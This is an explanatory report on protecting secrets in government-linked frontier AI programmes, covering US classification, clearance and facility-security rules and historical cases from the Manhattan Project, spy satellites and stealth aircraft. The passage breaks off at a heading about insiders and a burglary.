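# Leak prevention in classified and government-linked frontier AI programmes

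## What a secret programme protects, and the tools it uses

Leak prevention means keeping protected information from people who have no right to it while other people use it every day. Governments developed most of its methods to protect weapons, codes and intelligence. Companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models currently available) have started to borrow those methods, partly because they fear theft by rivals and foreign states, and partly because some of them now work under government contracts and security rules. Some of this government-linked work is classified, meaning the law protects its contents even if the programme's existence is public. In a covert programme, the sponsor also hides the programme's existence, its purpose or the sponsor's involvement.

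The central difficulty for a large programme is that it must tell many people enough to do their work, and any of them can give away some of what they know. US rules address both sides of this problem. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the rules for classified information across the executive branch, requires agency heads to prevent "unnecessary access" to secrets while making them accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to everyone who qualifies.

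### Five kinds of AI secret

The people who run an AI programme may want to hide the model weights, the algorithmic insights behind them, the model's capabilities, the programme's plans and failures, or even its existence and scale. Distinguishing these is useful because a measure that protects one may not protect another.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored in files. Anyone who copies the files and has the hardware can run the model without understanding how it was developed. The owner keeps the original and may not notice the theft. Still, weights are probably the easiest of the five to guard by technical means, because a file has to leave by some route and a defender can count the machines that hold it and the accounts that can read it. RAND, a US research institute, proposed Security Levels 1 to 5 (SL1 to SL5) for AI systems mainly with weight theft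 in mind.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and findings that let a developer train a better model. Some are recorded in code and documents, but many are in researchers' heads, and researchers who change employers take them along without copying anything. Just knowing that a certain approach works may spare a rival many failed experiments, and a researcher can reveal that in one sentence. An employer can't search a departing researcher's memory or remove what is in it. It can sue over a broken confidentiality agreement, but courts are slow and can only act against people within their jurisdiction.

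Knowledge of capabilities spreads even more easily, because everyone who tests a model acquires it, including outside evaluators, early customers and officials. A rival who learns what a model can do still lacks the model, but knows what is possible and roughly what to try to build. Plans and failures, such as release dates, budgets, accidents and bad test results, typically come out in news reports, which contain little that would help a competitor build a model. These leaks harm reputation, bargaining position and public trust. The public has its strongest claim to know about plans and failures, and outsiders will also find it hardest to tell legitimate secrecy from concealment in these cases.

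Outsiders may discover that a programme exists, or how large it is, without help from an insider. A big AI programme needs chips, electricity, buildings and specialists, and a patient observer can combine evidence of each. Officials know this problem from other fields. The 2009 order lets them classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that no single item does.

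### Classification, clearance and need-to-know

US protection begins when an official with written authority to classify information judges that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The level depends on the expected harm: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". An official in significant doubt should choose the lower level or leave the information unclassified. The official also sets a date for the classification to end. The default is ten years and the maximum is 25, except for information that would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

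Officials may classify scientific and technological matters that relate to national security, and AI can qualify. Ownership is the larger obstacle, because the Obama administration's classification order covers only information that the US government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. On a plain reading, an official could not use the order to classify weights that a company trained with its own money for its own customers. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. Much of what a frontier company guards is therefore protected as a trade secret, without state vetting, until the company takes on government work.

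A security clearance is an official decision, made after a background investigation, to trust a person with classified information at a given level. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) makes clear that a clearance only makes a person eligible for access. He or she must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning that the task in hand requires the information. When colleagues talk or exchange papers, the person holding the information judges whether the other needs it, so the rule protects the information only about as well as the most lenient holder applies it. A shared computer system checks need-to-know only if an administrator has built that check into the permissions.

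Compartmentalisation replaces some of the holder's discretion with an access list. Managers divide the secret in advance so that each person sees only the part their job requires. Intelligence agencies do this with sensitive compartmented information. A special access programme adds access lists and safeguards beyond those normally required at the same classification level. Unless the President decides otherwise, only four cabinet secretaries, the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and their principal deputies may create one. If no statute requires the programme, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal criteria for access would not protect it. They must keep the number of such programmes at "an absolute minimum" and the number of people inside each "reasonably small". The rules still allow large projects, and contractors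 have built entire stealth aircraft under them.

### How a private company gains access

A company cannot apply for access on its own behalf. A government contracting agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, according to *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in the eCFR, the continuously updated online text of US federal regulations. A government security agency then decides whether the company as a whole may have access, and the result is commonly known as a facility clearance. For most contracts, that agency is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reports that DCSA covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts.

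To qualify, the company must exist under US law, have its premises in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider-threat programme must all hold clearances. DCSA approves storage of classified material separately from access to it, and some cleared facilities keep nothing classified on site.

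DCSA also examines foreign ownership, control or influence. The eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* treats a company as being under such influence when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could lead to unauthorised access or harm the performance of the contract. Because the test is power, a small investor with a veto could matter more than a large passive one. The company can propose safeguards, such as a special security agreement, but DCSA refuses the clearance if it judges that the influence remains too great for the national interest.

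A contractor may give an employee classified information only if the employee has a need-to-know, a favourable government determination and a signed non-disclosure agreement, and only up to the level of the company's own clearance. The regulation in the eCFR also forbids a company to build up "a cache of cleared employees". The company must keep its clearance requests to the minimum that the work needs, although it may put forward people who need access to prepare a bid. This constrains a company that doubles its workforce in a year, because it cannot get many new people vetted before it has the contract.

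Subcontractors must meet the same requirements. Each needs its own facility clearance before it handles anything classified, often with the prime contractor as sponsor, and must put forward its own employees for vetting. The prime contractor's clearance must be at least as high as that of any subcontractor, even if subcontractors do all the classified work. The time this takes is hard to establish. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post by Jones on a job board for cleared workers, reports that DCSA publishes no processing time and returns 67 percent of applications as incomplete.

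Facilities get little supervision after they are cleared. GAO counted 479 DCSA industrial security staff in fiscal year 2025, for more than 12,500 cleared facilities. They carried out just over 4,600 security reviews that year. At that rate, reviewing every facility would take between two and three years, but defence guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months.

### How many people hold clearances

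The newest official clearance headcount, in a footnote to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), is about 5.4 million people as of October 1, 2022. It includes people approved only for a sensitive job, who may never see classified material, and does not separate contractors from government staff. The total also deserves some caution because GAO found that 63 percent of the 305 clearance statistics it checked at seven agencies were inaccurate or incomplete.

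The latest available figures on the contractor share are from October 1, 2019. In its *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) counted 4,243,937 people eligible for classified information, of whom about 1.03 million, or 24 percent, worked for contractors. That share understates contractors' access, because they made up 32 percent of the 2.95 million people whom agencies had actually briefed into access, and about 38 percent of those with Top Secret access. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because ODNI placed several hundred thousand people from both groups in an unsorted category.

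Officials have at times treated even the contractor share of clearance holders as sensitive. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the clearance report for fiscal year 2016 omitted the contractor split included in earlier editions. A government spokesman said officials had removed information that "might be of value to our adversaries". Officials have also sought to reduce the total number of clearance holders. The watchdog group POGO attributed a 20 percent fall from the 2013 peak of 5.1 million partly to Edward Snowden's leaks that year and a mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard.

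### Leak, espionage, whistleblowing and accident

The damage from a leak may look the same however the secret got out, but investigators want to know whether anyone meant to disclose it, and on whose behalf. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper that applies personnel security to AI systems, similarly sorts harmful acts by people with access according to how deliberate the act was and how far an outside power directed it.

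A leak occurs when someone with access to information discloses it to the press, the public or anyone else not entitled to it. In 1984 Samuel Morison, a US Navy intelligence analyst, gave classified satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to the magazine *Jane's Defence Weekly*. Espionage is the secret collection of information for a foreign state or, in commercial espionage, for a rival company. In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling the names of the agency's Soviet sources to the KGB. A whistleblower discloses information to expose wrongdoing or danger, through a lawful channel or outside one. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, gave the *New York Times* the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because he believed successive governments had misled the public.

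Ellsberg's act was a leak because he went outside official channels, but its purpose also made it whistleblowing. The distinction made little legal difference, as prosecutors charged both him and Morison under the Espionage Act. Classified information stays classified even after a newspaper publishes it, until an official declassifies it.

An accidental exposure is a disclosure nobody intended, typically a data spill, in which classified information turns up on an unclassified system. GAO reports 815 security violations at cleared contractors in fiscal year 2025. Data spills made up 58.9 percent of them, according to a blog post based on the same data, k4i's *815 Security Violations, 1,032 Open Vulnerabilities*. That would be about 480 spills, far more than the few famous leaks and spy cases would suggest. Older records need careful reading because their compilers often used "leak" to mean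 loose talk. The official history of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, lists more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 of suspected espionage. Most of the 1,500 seem to have been inadvertent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*.

### What each tool can do, and what it costs

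Compartments limit what one person can give away. They work against spies, leakers and careless talkers without requiring managers to predict who will become one. They are also the only main tool that does much to protect algorithmic insights, because researchers cannot reveal ideas they never heard. Access control limits who can copy weights and documents. It also reduces accidental leaks, but it cannot stop people from sharing what they remember.

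Vetting screens people before they join, but Martin and Mercer write that most known human insiders turned to harmful acts only afterwards. Finding people already inside is the job of counterintelligence, which works to detect, mislead or stop the spying of others. It can be slow. The FBI arrested Ames in 1994, nine years after he started spying. US agencies now supplement counterintelligence with continuous vetting, in which automated checks of public and government records replace periodic reinvestigation. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, includes a DCSA estimate that these checks reveal problem behaviour three years earlier than before in high-risk posts and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. The checks will be less effective against someone whose finances and police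 record are clean, as a whistleblower's may well be. A trusted channel for complaints would probably do more than any of these tools to keep a whistleblower's disclosure out of the newspapers.

The loss of speed is easiest to see in vetting. In the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, the process took 220 days in the high tier, which covers Top Secret, and 109 days in the moderate tier, which covers Secret. The targets are 75 and 40. The Performance Accountability Council calls this unacceptable but expects improvement, because DCSA has cut its backlog by more than half and closing old cases raises the average. Agencies already let many people start work on the basis of a preliminary check, which saved an average of 132 days per case in 2025 but means they start before the investigation is finished. Continuous vetting also creates ongoing work. It produces about 1.13 actionable alerts per hundred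 people each quarter, so a programme with 5,000 cleared staff would have about 56 to follow up every three months, and very few of them are likely to concern a spy.

Compartments and access controls slow the work. An engineer waits for permission to read a colleague's results, or repeats an experiment that another team has finished. No agency publishes a figure for the slowdown.

Secrecy also leaves errors uncorrected, and this harm is the hardest to measure because the people who might count the errors cannot see them. The Obama administration forbade officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. Anyone with authorised access who thinks a classification improper may challenge it without retribution and appeal to an interagency panel. But a researcher in another compartment, who might have recognised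 a faulty safety test, lacks that access and does not know there is anything to challenge. Outside inspection is also weakest for the most sensitive special access programmes, where an agency head may restrict access by the Information Security Oversight Office, the government's monitor of the classification system, to the office's director.

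## The Manhattan Project: hidden from the public, open to Soviet spies

The United States first used most of these tools together on a very large scale in the Manhattan Project, which the Army took over in 1942. The Federation of American Scientists traces many later secrecy practices to it, including compartments, hidden budgets, cover stories and minimal notice to Congress. The project hid the bomb from the American public until the attack on Hiroshima in August 1945, and its investigators found no German or Japanese spies. But the Soviet Union, a wartime ally, obtained the design of the plutonium bomb from two separate sources.

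### Half a million workers, few of whom knew

Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but far more people worked on the project in total. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report to count about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and he estimates that roughly 485,000 of those hires came before the end of the war. The wartime estimate assumes that the project replaced about 17 percent of its workforce each month, and it may count some people twice. According to the personnel report, a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford, in Washington state, quit or lost their jobs in an average month. Each of them left with some knowledge of a secret site.

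The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford, which produced plutonium. The other main industrial site was Oak Ridge, Tennessee, officially the Clinton Engineer Works, where several plants separated uranium 235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of the camera company Kodak, operated the electromagnetic separation plant, and Union Carbide operated the gaseous diffusion plant. University laboratories in Chicago and Berkeley did much of the early research. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs, employed a couple of thousand people at most. So although half a million people helped to keep the secret, only a small fraction of them could have revealed how the weapon worked.

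That was largely the work of General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who commanded the project from September 1942. He later called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a history for intelligence officers, sets out his rules. Managers were to apply need-to-know and organise employees into small teams. Each team was to work on its own part of the job and was forbidden to discuss or inspect the work of others.

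Most plant workers knew only what happened at their own site, and they generally did not know what their building produced. Bill Wilcox, an Oak Ridge recruit, asked in his job interview what he would be working on and was told only that it was secret, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight*. Officials gave workers at the electromagnetic plant a plausible but false account of the process and the product. Because of this secrecy, security staff could say little about why silence mattered, so they appealed to patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front.

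Contractors saw somewhat more, but usually only one process or component. The Army had blueprints split up so that no recipient could infer a plant's purpose, and it told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place. Once the plants were running, their managers divided orders for raw materials among several firms. Even the laboratories could exchange only what a written agreement allowed. The June 1943 agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos named the people who could exchange information and listed the permitted subjects. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

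### The dispute over Los Alamos

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, ran it as a civilian laboratory. Groves had first wanted it to be a military unit with the scientists in uniform. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists Oppenheimer was trying to recruit, objected that a military environment did not suit research. Groves then promised in writing to keep the laboratory civilian through 1943, and he never militarised it.

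The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes how Oppenheimer accepted severe controls on contact with the outside world in exchange for open discussion within the laboratory. Censors read private mail, security officers monitored some long-distance calls, and for much of the war residents could leave the area only in emergencies. Inside, scientists could read any document that would help them work more effectively, and no rule limited what they said to one another. They also held a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's technical problems.

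Groves complained that the colloquium involved too much talk about the project as a whole. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit the scientific staff but exclude technicians. Groves also forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed this information for its work.

Groves believed that compartments made the project faster as well as safer, because curiosity about other people's work distracted scientists from their own. His critics believed that compartments slowed the project down. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, saying that working under the policy was like doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, told Congress after the war that compartments had kept scientists from realising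 that they could make enough uranium 235 for bombs. Without them, he said, the bomb could have been ready eighteen months earlier.

Szilard had long opposed the policy, and nobody can check his figure. But some people closer to Groves had similar worries. Richard Tolman, his scientific adviser, feared in June 1943 that the rules for exchange between Chicago and Los Alamos would be too strict. James Franck, another Chicago physicist, conceded in September 1945 that the officers had been right to be unrelenting, but said the policy had wasted talent and "precious time". The policy also served purposes other than security. British scientists who arrived in late 1942 found that the Americans used it as an excuse to withhold information from them.

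### 1,500 leaks and the spies the Army did catch

Security had been loose before the Army took over. In a 1965 interview, Groves recalled that an officer named John Lansdale had gone to Berkeley without revealing his job and collected a good deal of secret information by listening. Groves later put Lansdale in charge of a counterintelligence staff of about 200, many of them young lawyers, former detectives and insurance investigators, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014), citing the project's official history, reports that some agents worked under cover, including one who spent more than two years as a hotel clerk.

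That history, the Manhattan District History, is the source of the 1,500 leak cases and 100 suspected espionage cases mentioned earlier. It also lists more than 1,000 investigations of suspected subversion and about 200 of suspected sabotage. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) reported the suspected espionage and sabotage as 100 confirmed cases of espionage and 200 acts of sabotage, but the National Counterintelligence Center found no definitely established case of sabotage by enemy agents. Someone did drive nails into electric cables at Oak Ridge, but the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

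Many of the leak cases were trivial. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Scientists at Los Alamos were careless, and night patrols there collected about thirty unlocked documents a week. The project acted on more than 1,200 violations of its rules for classified material, usually by reprimanding the employee and warning them about the Espionage Act.

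Investigators also caught real spies. By February 1943 the FBI and Army counterintelligence knew that employees of the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to Communist Party members, who took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into posts where it could watch them. In April 1944 the FBI discovered a Soviet agent who had recruited several employees of the Chicago laboratory. One of these recruits, an Army reserve officer, had already gone to a post in northern Canada, and security officers confiscated highly classified papers from his baggage. Dismissal and a remote posting were safer than prosecution because a trial would have drawn attention to the project.

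The Army knew that Soviet agents were after the project, and these cases make it hard to accept the New York Times' conclusion that the government was unaware of Soviet ambitions. As Aftergood shows, the Army mistakenly thought it had stopped the agents before they obtained any substantial information. The spies at Berkeley had worked through party members and consular officials, whom the FBI was already watching, but those at Los Alamos mostly used couriers whom nobody suspected.

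### Keeping the project out of the newspapers

During the war, American editors voluntarily followed a code of subjects to avoid. Groves hesitated to add atomic energy to it because he feared the request might do more harm than good, presumably by telling every editor what the government wanted to hide. He gave way when an official at the Office of Censorship insisted there was no other way. On June 28, 1943, the office asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons, uranium, plutonium or several other elements. Army staff checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. The censors allowed local papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford to print some news about the sites, because complete silence about thousands of new workers and confiscated farms would have attracted more attention.

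The system leaked several times. In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that the Senate's Truman Committee would investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state. At about the same time, newspapers in Tennessee repeated an official's remark that the Clinton Engineer Works was making a weapon that might end the war. Censors had both stories withdrawn before they spread widely. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* published a column about a secret city in New Mexico that named Oppenheimer as its head and repeated local rumours about its work. Withholding information could also be revealing. American physicists had been holding back papers on uranium fission since 1940, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed their absence from the journals and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

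Congress paid for the project mostly without knowing what it was. At first the money came from a general budget for Army engineering. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and President Roosevelt had senior officials brief three House leaders in February and four senators in June. The legislators promised to get the funding approved without discussion. For most of the following year, these seven were almost the only members of Congress able to question a $2 billion programme, and they had agreed not to do so in public. Congressman Albert Engel, who had heard rumours of waste, demanded an inspection in February 1945. Officials persuaded him not to object on the House floor, and he toured Oak Ridge with four colleagues in May. According to an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Harry Truman, whose Senate committee investigated war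 spending, knew nothing of the project until he became President in April 1945, as far as Groves knew.

### The spies the Army missed

Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security force did not catch any spies at Los Alamos. The National Counterintelligence Center says that agents learned of the espionage there in late summer 1945, but this is hard to reconcile with the arrests, which began only in 1950. The main breakthrough came from Venona, a US effort to decipher Soviet cables sent from 1940 to 1948. The government kept Venona secret until 1995.

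**Klaus Fuchs** was a German physicist and Communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. He was already spying when he came to the United States with a group of British scientists. Groves had insisted that Britain vet its own people, but its security service, MI5, had only one day to review Fuchs's case, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. At Los Alamos he joined the Theoretical Division and worked on implosion, the method of detonating a plutonium bomb by compressing its core with explosives. He gave detailed design information, including sketches of the bomb, to the courier Harry Gold. He spied for ideological reasons, and later described dividing his mind into two compartments, one for his friendships and one for his spying. Venona led investigators to him in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

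**Theodore Hall**, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1944, when he was 19. His information on implosion reached Moscow before Fuchs's, and the Department of Energy considers it an important confirmation of what Fuchs supplied. According to KGB files, Hall explained that the Soviet Union should keep abreast of the bomb so that no one could blackmail it. In old age he similarly cited the balance of power. Wellerstein suspects that a teenager's ego also had much to do with it. Venona identified Hall too, but he was never charged. He did not confess, and prosecutors could not use the decrypts without revealing that US codebreakers had read Soviet cables. Gold could not testify against him because Hall had used a different courier.

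**David Greenglass** was an Army machinist who came to Los Alamos from Oak Ridge in 1944. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him. Greenglass was a Communist, but family loyalty and some money also motivated him. He passed on sketches of implosion-system parts he had seen in the machine shop. Fuchs's confession led the FBI to Gold, and Gold's led it to Greenglass in June 1950. The FBI arrested Rosenberg in July, and the government executed him and his wife Ethel in 1953.

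**George Koval** worked for Soviet military intelligence. He was born in Iowa, emigrated to the Soviet Union with his parents, and returned to the United States in 1940 as a trained agent. The US Army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge, and later to a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that made polonium for the device that started the bomb's chain reaction. He monitored radiation safety, which took him into parts of the sites that most workers never saw. Russian accounts credit him with passing on valuable information about polonium, but outsiders have had little opportunity to verify those accounts. He left the country in 1948, before American investigators knew what he had done. Most Americans first heard of him in 2007, when Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous award.

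**Oscar Seborer**, an Army technician from a Communist family, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and helped monitor the seismic effects of the first atomic test. He left for Europe in 1951 and settled in Moscow. Klehr and Haynes (2019) found his story in declassified FBI files and published it in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. The FBI learned of him in 1955 through Jack Childs, an informant in the American Communist Party. A lawyer who had been an intermediary for the Seborers told Childs, in a note that he then burned, that Oscar had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". This account is secondhand, and what Seborer passed on remains uncertain. Carr and McGehee (2021), two historians at Los Alamos, write in *The fourth atomic spy* that laboratory documents contradict the claim that he was the most damaging of the spies.

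### Would tighter compartments have stopped them?

Tighter compartmentalisation would probably not have stopped Fuchs. He knew about implosion because calculating it was his job, so Groves's rule would have entitled him to that knowledge. Hall also worked on implosion. He would have missed the colloquium in a compartmentalised laboratory, but he could still have reported his own experiments.

The compromise between Groves and Oppenheimer should already have excluded Greenglass and Seborer from the colloquium, since neither belonged to the scientific staff. Greenglass could still describe the parts that passed through his machine shop. Koval's case shows another limit of compartmentalisation, which is that some jobs, including safety monitoring, cannot be done from within a single compartment.

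Stricter rules would have reduced how much each spy could learn. They might also have made it harder for the Soviet Union to check one source against another, which mattered because its scientists feared that the Americans had planted false designs. But theorists, explosives experts and metallurgists had to work together to solve implosion, so such rules could well have delayed the bomb.

Better vetting would have been more likely to stop Fuchs, who had been a Communist activist, but it too would have taken time. Groves knowingly put speed ahead of security in Oppenheimer's case. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party, but Groves ordered his clearance the next month on the grounds that he was "absolutely essential to the project". Groves was probably right about Oppenheimer, but the same willingness to put speed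 first also let Fuchs through with a one-day review.

### The Smyth Report and the value of the stolen secrets

After Hiroshima, the government published part of the secret itself in the Smyth Report, an official account by the physicist Henry Smyth that appeared on August 12, 1945. According to the Atomic Archive, the report was meant to satisfy public curiosity without giving away atomic secrets. Some officials believed that citizens of a democracy should know about such a weapon, and that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the contents anyway. Groves also wanted a single approved text so that the tens of thousands of former employees who could now talk to reporters would know what they could discuss and what they still had to keep secret.

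The report omitted important technical details, but it helped the Soviet programme more than Groves expected. Soviet engineers used it as a general guide to separating uranium and as a list of problems to solve, and it showed them which approaches the Americans had found worth pursuing. The historian Michael Gordin judges that critics who objected to its release were "more right than wrong". Groves had concentrated on protecting advanced details, some of which spies had already supplied.

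The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium design. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, estimated that without intelligence from the American project, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, about two or three years later. But Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very difficult to measure, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen material and repeated the work independently. Most of the labour went into producing plutonium and enriched uranium. Spies passed on some information about those processes, but Soviet engineers had to work most of them out on their own.

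## Spy satellites and stealth aircraft built by contractors

The Manhattan Project had to hide the bomb from the public for about three years during a war. The spy satellite and stealth aircraft programmes of the Cold War lasted much longer, and most of the people who built the hardware worked for private companies and lived in ordinary towns. Some of these companies kept their secrets for decades, but others lost documents to a single employee with debts or a grudge, or in one case to burglars.

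### Special access programmes in practice

*Classification Management* (Joint Security Commission, 1994), part of a post-Cold War review of US security practice, reports that in the 1980s officials lost confidence in letting each holder of a secret judge who else needed it. They moved more and more information into special access programmes, where a programme manager decides who needs it. By 1994 the Defense Department had over a hundred of these programmes, many with their own compartments and subcompartments.

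A company that already held a facility clearance had to accept additional controls. The programme's manager kept a list of people with access, called a bigot list. Department of Defense rules apply need-to-know inside the programme as well, so people on the list did not see everything. The manager also wrote the programme's security rules and could require polygraph tests for access, so a company with several such contracts might have to follow several sets of rules. Some contractors received waivers from inspection by the Defense Investigative Service, which normally supervised cleared companies, and answered to the programme's own security office instead.

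The most secret programmes were unacknowledged, meaning officials would not confirm that they existed. Officials hid each programme's funding in the budget under a code name or inside another account. Congress became less tolerant of this in the late 1980s. The Congressional Research Service (1989) describes legislation that required the Pentagon to explain its criteria for creating special access programmes, and the President to report on each one every year. Legislators also declared that the Pentagon could publish unclassified data on the B-2 stealth bomber and two other projects without harming national security. The Air Force released a cost estimate for the B-2 in December 1988.

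Some programmes went further and hid the connection between the company and the government. Agencies paid for "sterile" telephone lines that did not reveal who the contractor's customer was. The Joint Security Commission found one contractor with 200 of them, installed next to 318 secure lines for classified work. Under a cover contract, the company orders parts in its own name for a plausible commercial project, so a supplier can deliver a winch or a lens without learning who will use it or why. The CIA built an entire ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, this way.

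Supporters of the system could cite how quickly the Air Force and Lockheed developed the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* reports that it was flying thirty-one months after the decision to develop it. Lockheed gave the job to its Skunk Works, a small engineering group kept apart from the rest of the company. But secrecy may explain only part of this speed. Many people told the commission that managers also created special access programmes to simplify purchasing, gather a team of specialists and limit oversight, any of which could have sped up the work.

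The restrictions mostly harmed people outside the list. Engineers working on the same technology for another agency might not know that a programme existed, so the government could pay for the same invention several times. In one case the commission found two military services and the Department of Energy working on the same application. One service ran it as a Top Secret special access programme and authorised deadly force to protect it, while the Department of Energy treated it as ordinary Secret information. All three managers knew about the other programmes but refused to agree on a common standard.

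Managers also tended to protect everything in a compartment equally. A general compared this to using a hundred players to defend every blade of grass on a baseball field, when four could have guarded home plate. Military commanders sometimes learned of a new weapon too late to train with it, or under restrictions so tight that they could not include it in their plans.

### What companies kept secret, and what reporters guessed

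CORONA, the first successful American spy satellite programme, began in 1958 under the cover name Discoverer, which officials described as a scientific and engineering project. In August 1960 the CIA and the Air Force recovered the first film from orbit, and the satellites flew until 1972. Lockheed, General Electric, Itek, Eastman Kodak and other firms divided the work, so the total headcount is hard to establish. Reporters suspected early on that Discoverer had a military purpose, but they did not know the details of the cameras or what the pictures showed. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, notes that President Carter first acknowledged satellite photography in October 1978. President Clinton declassified CORONA itself in 1995.

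HEXAGON, its much larger successor, flew from 1971 to 1986. Each satellite carried four capsules that returned film to Earth, and an aircraft caught each capsule by its parachute. Perkin-Elmer, an optics company, built the camera system in Danbury, Connecticut, and more than 1,000 people in the area were working on it at one point in the 1970s. They called the CIA "the customer", met its representatives in a room with scrambled telephones, and sometimes travelled under false names. They could not tell their families what they did. Bobowick's *Finally Speaking Secrets From The Cold War* recounts that Oscar Berendsohn, an engineer who had kept silent since 1967, was 87 when he described the work to a local newspaper.

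The government declassified the HEXAGON spy satellite in September 2011. Danbury's mayor, Mark Boughton, then found out what his father had helped to build, according to HamletHub's *Danbury Built Spy Satellite "Big Bird" Declassified*. Journalists had been calling the satellite "Big Bird" since the 1970s, so people who followed space launches already knew it existed. George H. W. Bush also visited the Danbury plant while he was director of the CIA, and anyone who recognised him could have guessed who the customer was. The workers' silence protected the details of the camera system and Perkin-Elmer's part in building it.

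The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency that ran these satellites, was secret from 1961 to 1992. The National Security Archive traces the first press mention to a 1971 *New York Times* article, which was so brief that no other journalist followed it up. In 1973 a congressional report disclosed the office by mistake, and the *Washington Post* published a long article about it. For some years afterwards, Pentagon spokesmen confirmed that the NRO existed if a reporter asked, but they later stopped. An official memorandum, which The Black Vault published as *History of NRO Security Breaches, January 7, 1974*, reviewed earlier press mentions of the office.

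John McLucas, the NRO's director in the early 1970s, suggested declassifying its existence. Richard Helms, the head of the CIA, worried that one harmless admission would lead to damaging ones. On September 18, 1992, the Department of Defense acknowledged the office in a one-page *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992). Helms's fear looks exaggerated in hindsight, since most of the NRO's personnel and activities were still classified two years later, and HEXAGON remained secret for 19 years after the acknowledgement.

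The F-117 first flew in June 1981, and the Pentagon acknowledged it in November 1988. By then the Air Force had bought 52 and lost three in crashes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Ends Long Silence on Stealth Fighter* (1988). Pilots flew only at night from Tonopah, an isolated base in Nevada. MiGFlug's *Lockheed F-117 Nighthawk*, a commercial history of the aircraft, adds that staff commuted from another base on unmarked airliners, and that the Air Force kept ordinary A-7 attack jets at Tonopah as a cover story for the flights and personnel. The fleet also needed mechanics, guards and fuel crews, so the Air Force and Lockheed probably had to trust a few thousand people with the secret.

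Reporters had speculated for years about a stealth fighter, which they generally called the F-19. In 1986 a toy company sold a model kit of it with smooth curves, while the real aircraft was made of flat panels. The public knew roughly what the Air Force had bought but not its shape, the detail that would have helped a Soviet radar engineer. The Air Force revealed the shape gradually, with a murky photograph in 1988 and a public showing in April 1990.

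In all four cases, informed outsiders had guessed the main fact well before officials disclosed it. Critics told the Joint Security Commission that agencies often used cover to hide what newspapers had already widely reported. Reporters also sometimes helped keep secrets. *Aviation Week*, a trade magazine, agreed not to publish details it had learned about the KH-11 satellite, HEXAGON's successor. In return, officials briefed it on Soviet projects, including a space shuttle, as Covault (2016), a former editor there, recalls in *The Inside Story of How Aviation Week’s Decision to Sit on One*.

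### Three insiders and a burglary

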